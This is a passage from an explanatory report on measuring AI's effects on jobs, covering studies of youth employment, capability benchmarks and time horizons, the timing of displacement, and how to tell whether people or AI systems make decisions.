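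William Rodgers and Alice Kassens also describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy. The employment rate among people aged 18 to 24 fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, while outcomes for those aged 25 to 64 were largely stable, according to CIO Dive. Higher Ed Dive reports that Rodgers and Kassens attribute about a third of the rise in youth unemployment to greater demand for skills needed in AI jobs. Even that third may not be displacement, because an employer can want different skills without having given the work to AI.

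Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adding controls. The table gives the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers two samples of firms, one followed since 2018 and the other since 2021.

| Control | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
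|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −17.4 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −18.5 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points | −5.9 points |
| All three | −8.0 points | −5.1 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference in the first sample and little in the second. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected software or consulting firms. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation, although weak hiring can outlast the rate rises that started it.

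A related explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. The estimate barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from the data, and it shrank only slightly when they removed technology firms. Over-hiring by technology companies therefore can't account for most of the gap, though other industries may also have over-hired.

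Education is the most serious difficulty. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the estimate by about half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other. With all three controls, the estimate isn't statistically significant in either sample.

The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. If so, the smaller estimate, which controls for education, is closer to AI's effect. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from courses and textbooks. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect being measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range.

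The pattern in occupations with few graduates gives some support to the second reading, because worse university teaching can't easily explain it. Where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment still fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and the divergence extended to workers up to age 30.

Other evidence suggests that AI played some part. Interest rates and schooling don't obviously explain why losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude for automation. The decline was sharpest in the states with the highest Claude use relative to their labour force, where employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%. Those states may differ in other ways that affect young workers, so the state comparison is suggestive at best.

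### Remote work

Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler propose that remote work made employers less willing to hire beginners. New employees learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm gains less from training them when its staff work from home. According to SIEPR, their paper *The Broken Ladder* (2026) found that hiring in remote-friendly occupations shifted towards experienced workers after the pandemic.

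The effect of remote work on junior hiring is hard to separate from the effect of AI because the same desk jobs tend to suit both. Lambert and Schindler included both in one regression, using data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. The relationship between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's payroll data and got the opposite result. When they considered AI exposure alone, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a fall of 1.06 percentage points in the junior share of new hires between 2019 and 2025. When they also included remote work, the fall associated with AI exposure grew to 1.52 points, and remote work no longer predicted a fall.

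The two teams disagree about which characteristic better predicts the decline in junior hiring. They followed nearly the same procedure, so differences in their data probably explain much of the disagreement. Professional profiles cover only people who choose to post them, while the ADP sample overrepresents large firms. Lambert and Schindler also defined junior workers by a seniority rating for each role, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age. A 40-year-old who retrains as a programmer is junior by the first definition but not by the second.

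*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) provides further evidence that remote work is a cause. It found some relationship between how suitable an occupation is for remote work and graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. Remote work and AI may also be connected, since there is some evidence that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

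### Young workers and the whole workforce

The Stanford and Yale findings can both be true because they measure different things. A large effect on a small group may barely change a national total, and the payroll figures show how small the group is.

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and in November 2022, 57% of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. This group was therefore less than 5.7% of the sample. Its shortfall was 21% of its original size, the difference between a fall of 11% and growth of 10%. That is at most 1.2% of total employment in the sample, spread over three and a half years. This estimate assumes that AI caused the whole shortfall and that nobody who lost or missed out on one of these jobs found other work.

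The dissimilarity index would show even less. If employers filled customer-service jobs with 40-year-olds instead of 22-year-olds, the occupation's share of employment would stay the same, and so would the index. The two studies' findings are therefore compatible. A single Dallas Fed analysis found both patterns. Exposure was linked to falling employment only among young workers, and the effect on total unemployment was slight at most.

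Fairlie and Wu's main result also conflicts less with the payroll data than it seems to. They found that recent graduates' unemployment did not spike in summer 2026 and did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they added people who said they wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. However, the recent graduates they studied include those in occupations that AI hardly affects. They also include people who wanted to be analysts but became shop assistants, who count as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data but are missing from exposed occupations in the payroll data.

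### Disagreements over facts

Studies of the same group also conflict. Among young workers, employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, according to the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. In the ADP data, the gap was 13.2 points.

The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the gaps are 21 and 23 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing much better than others and the payroll data shows them doing slightly worse. Revisions to how the Census Bureau weights its responses explain part of the difference. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at employers outside the ADP sample, in which case the 19% gap overstates the national loss.

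Studies of unemployment also conflict. SIEPR reports that since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. The choice of score may partly explain the difference, since SIEPR uses the Felten score, which rates abilities, while Kaymak's measure concerns tasks.

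Most of the US studies agree that exposed workers are not losing their jobs faster, but they disagree about who is failing to get hired. Kaymak found that unemployed people in exposed occupations are taking longer to find work. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, also found larger falls in job-finding rates among highly exposed workers. The Dallas Fed, by contrast, attributes most of the decline in young workers' employment to fewer people, such as new graduates, moving straight into a job from outside the labour force, rather than to low job-finding rates among the unemployed.

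Both could be true of different people. Statistics on unemployment by occupation normally use a person's last job, so they leave out graduates who have never had one. One exception to the agreement on layoffs is a study of unemployment insurance claims in California, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. It found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

### What sample sizes allow

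A national survey can be large enough to measure total employment well but too small to study young workers in exposed jobs. Suppose a survey finds 400 young people in more exposed jobs and 400 in less exposed ones, both before and after AI spread. Chance alone gives each count a typical error of about 20 people, or 5%. The relative gap between the two groups' changes in employment depends on all four counts, so its typical error is about 10% and its 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. A true gap of 19% could look like no gap. With 40,000 people in each count, the margin would be about 2 points.

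Chandar (2025) points out in *AI and Labor Markets* that the Current Population Survey has few respondents in any one combination of age and occupation. His work with that survey had led him to expect at most a minimal effect, but payroll data changed his mind about young workers. A null result from the survey is good evidence against mass displacement, but it provides little evidence about small groups such as customer-service agents aged 23.

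Even with millions of payroll records, the estimated effect is quite uncertain. The regression for workers aged 22 to 25 compares 608 occupations, whose employment changes for many reasons. The estimate of 17.9 points has a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 25 points. When the regression controls for education, the interval runs from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 1. Adding more employees from the same occupations would not narrow these intervals much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from differences between occupations.

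The gap in the American Community Survey is 2.2 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1. The interval includes zero but excludes the 13.2-point gap in the ADP data, so sampling error in the survey can't explain why the two sources differ.

A study can also cover many workers but very few exposed occupations. The investment firm Apollo found no statistically significant effect of AI on employment, but only 11 of the 321 occupations in its analysis counted as highly exposed, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026). The same study found that wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in those occupations, but the economist Ben Zipperer objected that the sample was too small to establish a connection. His objection applies equally to the finding of no effect on employment.

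### Comparing firms instead of occupations

Some researchers compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, a method that relies less on exposure scores. In the United States, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that employment of young workers fell at firms whose job advertisements indicated AI adoption. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard matched worker surveys to official records and found no difference in entry-level hiring between adopters and other firms. Chandar suggests that differences in national institutions, measures of adoption or statistical methods could explain the conflicting results.

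Firms choose whether to adopt AI, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret. SIEPR cites a study in which employment at adopting firms grew by 10% in two years. AI may have helped those firms expand, or firms that were already expanding may have been more willing to buy it. Hosseini and Lichtinger also noted that their two groups of firms differed in some ways before adoption.

Chandar proposes an experiment in which an AI company offers discounts to randomly chosen firms and researchers follow their employment for months or years. Because the choice is random, firms with and without the discount would be alike on average, so researchers could attribute a later difference in employment to the discount and the AI use it encouraged. The experiment would still miss jobs lost at competitors, and if those competitors were in the comparison group, their losses would make AI look better for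 employment than it was.

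## Dating displacement

Chandar's proposed experiment would follow firms for months or years. The length matters because an employer can take years to change its staffing after AI becomes able to do the work. Any date for displacement therefore depends on which step in this process the forecaster is dating. The steps at an imaginary insurer might look like this.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| AI can process claims to the insurer's standard | March 2026 |
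| The insurer buys the software | January 2027 |
| Managers reorganise the claims department around it | February 2028 |
| The department has 10% fewer staff | September 2028 |
| Annual statistics for 2028 appear | April 2029 |

The first and last dates are three years apart. The order can also change, because an insurer that expects good software soon may stop hiring before the software works. Expert surveys on when all work will be automated concern a much later threshold than any of these.

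### When AI can do the work

Researchers usually date when AI systems became capable of a task by giving them work that people have already done and comparing the results, so the date depends on the test.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by an AI system and a professional. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the AI's work or called it a tie. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026.

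The Remote Labor Index, developed by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects. Most came from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, according to Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects at launch in October 2025. About eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

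*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The main reason for the gap is probably that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that usually produce text or office files, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of animation, 3D design, audio and other work that AI systems do less well. A freelance project can also fail because of one bad part. When asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model.

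The evidence doesn't support project length as the explanation. In the Remote Labor Index, the success rate doesn't fall on projects that take a person longer, and if anything it rises slightly. Current AI systems fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish some long coding jobs in minutes.

The software around a model also affects the date of displacement. According to Brand and Burnham, AI systems in the first round of the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. In the latest round they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI system that criticised drafts. Some of the rise in scores from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore probably came from the extra time and software rather than better models.

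The choice of judge also affects the date. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators passed 6.25%. A forecaster who set a threshold of 15% would say that it was reached with GPT-5.5 according to the automated judge, but only with the stronger Fable 5 according to human evaluators.

Even a perfect score on either test would not show when a whole job will be automated. Both tests give the worker everything they need at the start, and neither allows for questions to the client or changes of plan. Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on GDPval when they had less context. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI systems score highly, professionals will spend more of their time delegating and checking work.

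### Capability measured in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of task that a system can complete. For the original study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and had AI systems attempt the same ones. For each system they then fitted a curve equivalent to

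*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. It is not how long the system can work unattended.

A business may need a system that succeeds more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. A system with a ten-hour horizon at 50% would complete only tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, closing a fivefold gap would take about 16 months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives 14 months, based on a fourfold gap. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates as high as 95%, which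 some employers would require.

More recent horizons are longer but less certain. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The longest tasks in the original set took people about 30 hours, and few were that long. If a system completes nearly all the tasks, the results can't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend to tasks of a working week, month and year, follows METR's rule of leaving out models above the 16-hour limit.

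The choice of tasks also affects the trend. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), when METR revised its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, although the models had not changed.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR estimated how long people would take to do these tasks. AI systems did worse on work that required judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A date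 for displacement based on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be too early for work that only an expert can assess.

### Turning measurement errors into months

Because time horizons grow exponentially, even a large error in their length shifts a forecast date by a limited amount. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that differences between the people METR timed could make horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about five months.

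The choice of which human workers to time makes a bigger difference. On a small set of tasks from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At the same four-month doubling time, a task that takes a maintainer a day would come within AI's time horizon 9 to 17 months later if METR timed contractors instead. For an employer who wants to replace experienced staff, the later date is the relevant one.

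A more serious problem is that equal multiples of time may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating from years when systems crossed the easier range could give dates that are too early.

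Task length also seems to affect difficulty differently outside software. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers rate AI's answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. For tasks of about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. A tenfold increase in task time lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points.

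This flatter curve makes the same improvement look much faster when expressed as task length. On the curve from Mertens and colleagues, a rise from 60% to 70% success is equivalent to handling tasks about 43 times as long at the same success rate. On METR's steeper curve, the tasks are only about 1.7 times as long. Mertens and colleagues can therefore report from the same data that task length doubles every 2.7 months and that the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. The second figure is more useful to an employer who must correct the failures.

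If the trend continues, by 2030 AI would complete 88% to 97% of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard, and 78% to 91% of them better than an average worker would. Mertens and colleagues call this a particularly fast scenario because progress may slow. The projection covers only tasks that GPT-4 had classified as ones where a language model could save time.

Records from AI companies may eventually be a better guide to timing than tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in everyday research than METR's trend implies. He also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon, the length of task AI completes with 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in forecasts based on that trend. This is good evidence against using horizons measured in tests to date when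 AI can do real work. But employees choose which tasks to give AI, and if they choose harder ones as it improves, the records will understate its progress.

### When firms adopt and reorganise

Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption and economic growth lagging indicators because earlier technologies spread slowly. Many firms are still at an early stage with AI. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet*, Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could now automate or assist with 41% of work tasks, but that only about a third of firms' experiments with it succeed. He blames poor data and a lack of training, and expects the delay to be temporary.

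The delay can be much shorter for freelancers, because a client can stop commissioning articles without reorganising a department or dismissing anyone. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites a study in which postings for freelance writing and coding work exposed to AI fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. New work can appear at the same time. Southern also reports 87% growth in listings for people to clean up AI's output, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. OpenAI and Upwork have a commercial interest in that finding, and growth in AI-related projects doesn't show how much other work disappeared.

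When a company reorganises, output per worker can fall before rising above its starting point, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Output falls at first because staff spend time preparing data, learning new software and changing procedures, none of which adds to current output.

Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each make 10 units a week. While they adapt to AI inspection software, output per worker falls to 9.5 units, so the factory needs about 105 people to make the same 1,000 units. Two years later, output per worker is 12.5 units and the factory needs 80. A researcher who measured employment only while the workers were adapting could conclude that AI creates jobs.

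Some evidence from US manufacturing supports this pattern. Goldschlag summarises a study by McElheran and co-authors that used several rounds of the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey. Labour productivity fell in the short term at firms that adopted AI, but these firms later grew and performed better. The survey's AI questions cover use up to 2022, so they provide little evidence about chatbots. Office software may also need less reorganisation than a production line.

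A disappointing early result may not be the start of a J-curve, because software that never works also reduces productivity at first. An early dip is evidence of later displacement only if similar firms that adopted sooner have already recovered from theirs.

### When employment changes

Two firms that need to shrink by the same amount can do so at different times. Suppose each employs 100 people, loses a fifth of its staff to resignation or retirement every year, and normally replaces them all. Because of AI, each firm then needs only 80 people. One lays off 20 people at once, and the other stops hiring and gets down to 80 in about a year as people leave.

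| | Layoffs | Unfilled vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount after one month | 80 | about 98 |
| Headcount after six months | 80 | about 90 |
| Headcount after about a year | 80 | 80 |
| Hires in the first year (normally 20) | 16 | 0 |
| Hires in the second year | 16 | about 16 |

A headcount after six months would show twice as much displacement at the first firm, though both end up with the same number of staff. The first firm's cuts may also produce a dated announcement or legal notice. The second firm's vacancies disappear gradually, and each one looks like ordinary turnover.

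Hiring figures would show the second firm's change much earlier than its headcount would. They would also exaggerate it, because hiring falls by 100% in the first year while the permanent fall in both hiring and headcount is only 20%. Young people looking for a first job would feel the effect immediately, though some of it would be temporary.

Job losses that AI made possible years earlier can happen all at once in a recession. A firm that needs only 80 people after adopting AI might keep 100 while sales are growing, to avoid the cost and disruption of layoffs. If a recession then reduces its work by 10%, it needs only 72 people and dismisses 28. Without AI, it would have needed 90 and dismissed 10. All 28 losses would appear in employment statistics during the recession, even though the firm had been using AI for years. This is one reason it is hard to establish when jobs exposed to AI began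 to decline.

A recession could instead slow job cuts at a firm that shrinks by leaving vacancies unfilled, unless the firm also started dismissing people. Fewer people resign when other jobs are scarce.

### When the statistics show it

The publication lags of the main US sources differ by more than two years. The table draws on Goldschlag, except for the last row, which is inferred from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' two-year schedule.

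| Source | What it can date | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms' use of AI | Every two weeks, for a period less than a month earlier |
| Current Population Survey | Employment and unemployment | Monthly, with little delay |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Employment and pay by occupation | Yearly, in March or April of the following year |
| Annual Business Survey | Firms' use of AI and its reported effects | About two years late, and AI questions only in some years |
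| Annual Integrated Economic Survey | Spending on AI, from the 2025 round | In mid-2026, the latest data were for 2023 |
| Displaced worker survey | Layoffs and closures | Next survey in January 2028 |

The sources published soonest provide the least detail. The Current Population Survey is too small to follow young workers in exposed jobs and has no questions about AI. The annual occupational statistics are better for individual occupations, but a fall in employment in early 2026 would not appear in them until spring 2027. If the 2025 figures on AI spending take as long as the 2023 ones did, they may not be available until 2028.

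Goldschlag notes that the longer a firm has used AI, the harder it is for the firm to separate AI's effects from those of other investments it made because of AI. Employers' answers about what AI caused are therefore likely to be most reliable in the first years of use, when the effects may still be small.

### Whether early effects predict later ones

Doug Elmendorf, a Harvard economist and former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on work so far have "very little predictive power" for its effects in 5, 10 or 15 years. He still thinks that significant job losses are very likely over the next couple of decades, but that most of the people affected will find new work. In one scenario he wrote with Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner, 3 million Americans, about 2% of the labour force, are out of work because of AI at any given time.

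The title of the Stanford payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, suggests the opposite, that losses among young workers are an early warning for everyone else. Tawil cites an earlier version of its findings in the case that AI will replace much white-collar labour within about a decade. Those he calls "the patient" expect the change to take several decades, because AI makes errors and organisations are slow to adapt.

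AI's rapid improvement supports Elmendorf's argument. Payroll records up to June 2026 mostly cover a period when the best AI systems failed at least 95% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Systems that could complete most of those projects might affect far more workers, and different ones. But his argument is stronger for the degree of displacement than for its type, because early losses could show which occupations are vulnerable even if they can't show how many jobs will be lost.

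Supporters of the view that young workers are a leading signal would need to show that occupations where young people lost ground first later lost older workers too. Those later losses would also have to follow the early ones more closely than exposure scores alone would predict, since otherwise the early losses would add no information. The later losses had not appeared by June 2026, when the payroll data still showed more people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations than in 2022. If hiring of young people recovered while older workers kept their jobs, a temporary hiring freeze would be the better explanation.

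If Elmendorf is right, then among equally exposed occupations, those with the largest early losses should be no more likely than the others to shrink over the following five or ten years. A large rise in unemployment by 2031 would not by itself prove him right, because the rise might still be concentrated in the occupations that declined first.

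## Measuring who makes the decisions

Decisions can pass to AI without any change in employment. A loan officer who signs whatever the software recommends keeps formal authority but has lost effective authority if her judgement no longer affects which loans the bank makes.

A loan officer may follow the software's recommendations because she lacks time to review applications, or because the bank may blame her for a bad loan if she overrode the software but not if she followed it. The software may also determine which facts she sees. Her job title and signature are the same in each case, so neither can show who really decides.

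### What 99% agreement can mean

Suppose the software recommends approving or refusing each of 1,000 applications, and a loan officer signs all 1,000 decisions. She follows the software in 990 cases and overrides it in 10, so the agreement rate is 99% and the override rate is 1%. Two very different officers could produce this record.

| | Officer who checks | Officer who defers |
|---|---|---|
| Would have agreed with the software anyway | 990 | 850 |
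| Would have decided differently alone | 10 | 150 |
| Overrode the software | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 99% | 99% |
| Gave up her own decision | 0 of 10 | 140 of 150 (93%) |

The last row is (*D* − *O*) ÷ *D*, where *D* is the number of cases in which the officer, deciding alone, would have disagreed with the software and *O* is the number of overrides. The formula assumes that she overrides the software only when her own judgement differs. The software changed none of the first officer's decisions and 140 of the second's, but the agreement rate can't show this because it leaves out *D*.

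*D* is a counterfactual, like employment without AI, but a bank can observe it for a sample of cases. It could pick 200 of each officer's applications at random and have her record her decision before she sees the software's recommendation. The first officer would disagree with the software about twice and the second about 30 times. The main weakness of this test is that officers may take more care over the sampled applications than usual.

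Psychologists who study advice use a similar calculation for decisions about amounts. They divide the change in a person's answer by the change the adviser proposed. If a loan officer would have lent £10,000, the software proposes £20,000 and she settles on £18,000, the advice has a weight of 8,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.8.

The second officer may have changed her mind in all 140 cases because she read the software's reasons and found evidence she had missed. She would then still have been making the decisions, with the software as a good adviser. The bank could test this by inserting 40 recommendations that experienced colleagues know to be wrong, and stopping any resulting decisions before they reach applicants. An officer who catches 36 of them is exercising judgement, while one who catches 2 is simply approving what the software recommends, even if it is so accurate that her approvals rarely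 do any harm.

Review time is a proxy that is easier to collect. An officer who signs 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day spends an average of 29 seconds on each, which is probably too little to read an application. But a longer average wouldn't prove that she had formed her own view, since she might leave the file open while she answers email.

The agreement rate also depends on which decisions the bank counts and whether it weights them by value. If the 990 loans were for £10,000 each and the 10 overrides were on loans of £1 million each, the officer overrode the software on 1% of decisions but about half of the money. If the software had already rejected another 4,000 applications that no officer saw, she took part in only a fifth of the decisions.

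### Levels of automation and of human agency

Engineers faced a similar problem with cockpits and control rooms long before language models. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed the standard scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1, a person does everything without the computer's help. At level 4, the computer suggests one option. At level 5, it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the person vetoes the option within a limited time. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

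They also separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This distinction helps describe the bank's software, which may largely automate the first two even though an officer has to approve the choice. The officer has little basis for disagreeing if all they see is a credit score and a green light.

The scale describes what the system may do before a person acts, which is close to describing formal authority. Both officers in the example work at level 5. If the bank instead issued loans automatically unless an officer objected within an hour, the level would rise to 6. But the outcomes would be the same for an officer who never objected.

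*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale, on which higher levels mean more human involvement. At H1 an AI system handles the whole task alone, at H3 the person and the system are equal partners, and at H5 the task depends entirely on the person. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations how much human involvement they wanted in their tasks, and asked AI experts how much those tasks required. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. The survey covered what workers want and what experts think AI could do, so it doesn't show who makes the decisions now.

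The two scales can therefore classify the same case differently. An expert who thinks the software could assess routine loan applications alone would rate the task H1, the least human involvement possible. On the older scale, the same task is at level 5 of 10 because the bank requires a signature. Conversely, if a lender lets unreliable software issue loans by itself and informs staff afterwards, the task is at level 7 on the older scale, but an expert might rate it H4 because the software needs a person's help to do it properly.

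### How much independence users give AI agents

Researchers can also study how people supervise an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs, to reach a goal. The usual measures are how long the agent runs before it stops, how often the user lets it act without reading each request for approval, and how often the user interrupts it.

Running time is easy to record but depends on speed as well as independence. An agent may run for an hour because it is waiting for a slow test, and a faster model could make the same decisions in ten minutes. A long run is also weak evidence of the agent's authority if the user specified every step beforehand.

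Counting approvals and counting interruptions can lead to opposite conclusions about who makes the decisions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding tool, Claude Code, were more likely than new users to let it act without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often. They therefore appear to give up more control than new users when measured by approvals, but less when measured by interruptions. A plausible explanation is that they watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each step. A low interruption rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because it could mean that the agent is doing well or that nobody is watching.

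A software update can also change what an approval means. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reports that Anthropic set 14 August 2026 as the date for making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for subscribers to three of its plans. In that mode, an automated classifier reviews and approves most actions in the user's place. A researcher who compared July with September might see human approvals fall sharply even if users were no more willing to delegate. The periods before and after the change would need separate data series, as with the Census Bureau's new question about AI use.

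The choice of sessions also affects the results. Anthropic studied about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Interactive sessions are well suited to studying how people direct an agent, but a sample limited to them would leave out agents that other software starts on a schedule, with no user present. For its wider Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) estimates the "degree of autonomy afforded to Claude" by having Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts. This method covers more kinds of work than approval logs do, but it relies on a model's judgement instead of a recorded action.

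### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has also tried to measure how far AI has taken over its own research and development (R&D). Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The paper reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, based on August data, up from under 1% in February.

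The levels come from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that considered O\*NET's descriptions too broad for this purpose. One task O\*NET lists for computer scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated AI's part in each task from 0 to 5. One of these tasks is monitoring a training run and catching problems as they emerge.

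The next table combines the August results in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* with that scale. The level 3 share is the combined total for levels 3 and 4, which was over 90%, minus the 26% at level 4.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, occasional help, or useful assistance while a person mostly drives | Under 10% in total |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions | Over 64% |
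| 4, leads | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

The important boundary for decision-making is between levels 3 and 4. At level 3 a person still "makes calls and stitches things together", in Epoch AI's wording, while at level 4 the person mainly responds to what the AI has done. But the scale doesn't measure whether that response is a careful review. The loan software would probably be at level 4 with either officer, since it does most of the work and a person approves the result.

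The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is also open to interpretation, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Suppose a company has 100 research tasks of equal size, with 26 at level 4 and 65 at level 3. If a new rater interpreted "a high-level ask" more loosely and moved 15 borderline tasks from level 3 to level 4, the index would rise from 26% to 41% without any change in how people worked.

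The index's main weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The models worked from Slack messages and other internal records. A researcher might spend two days thinking about an experiment and then type "go ahead", leaving a record with two words from her and thousands from Claude. A model rating the work by its text could easily rate Claude as having led it. If Claude also wrote the summaries in those records, the rating would rest partly on Claude's own account of who did what.

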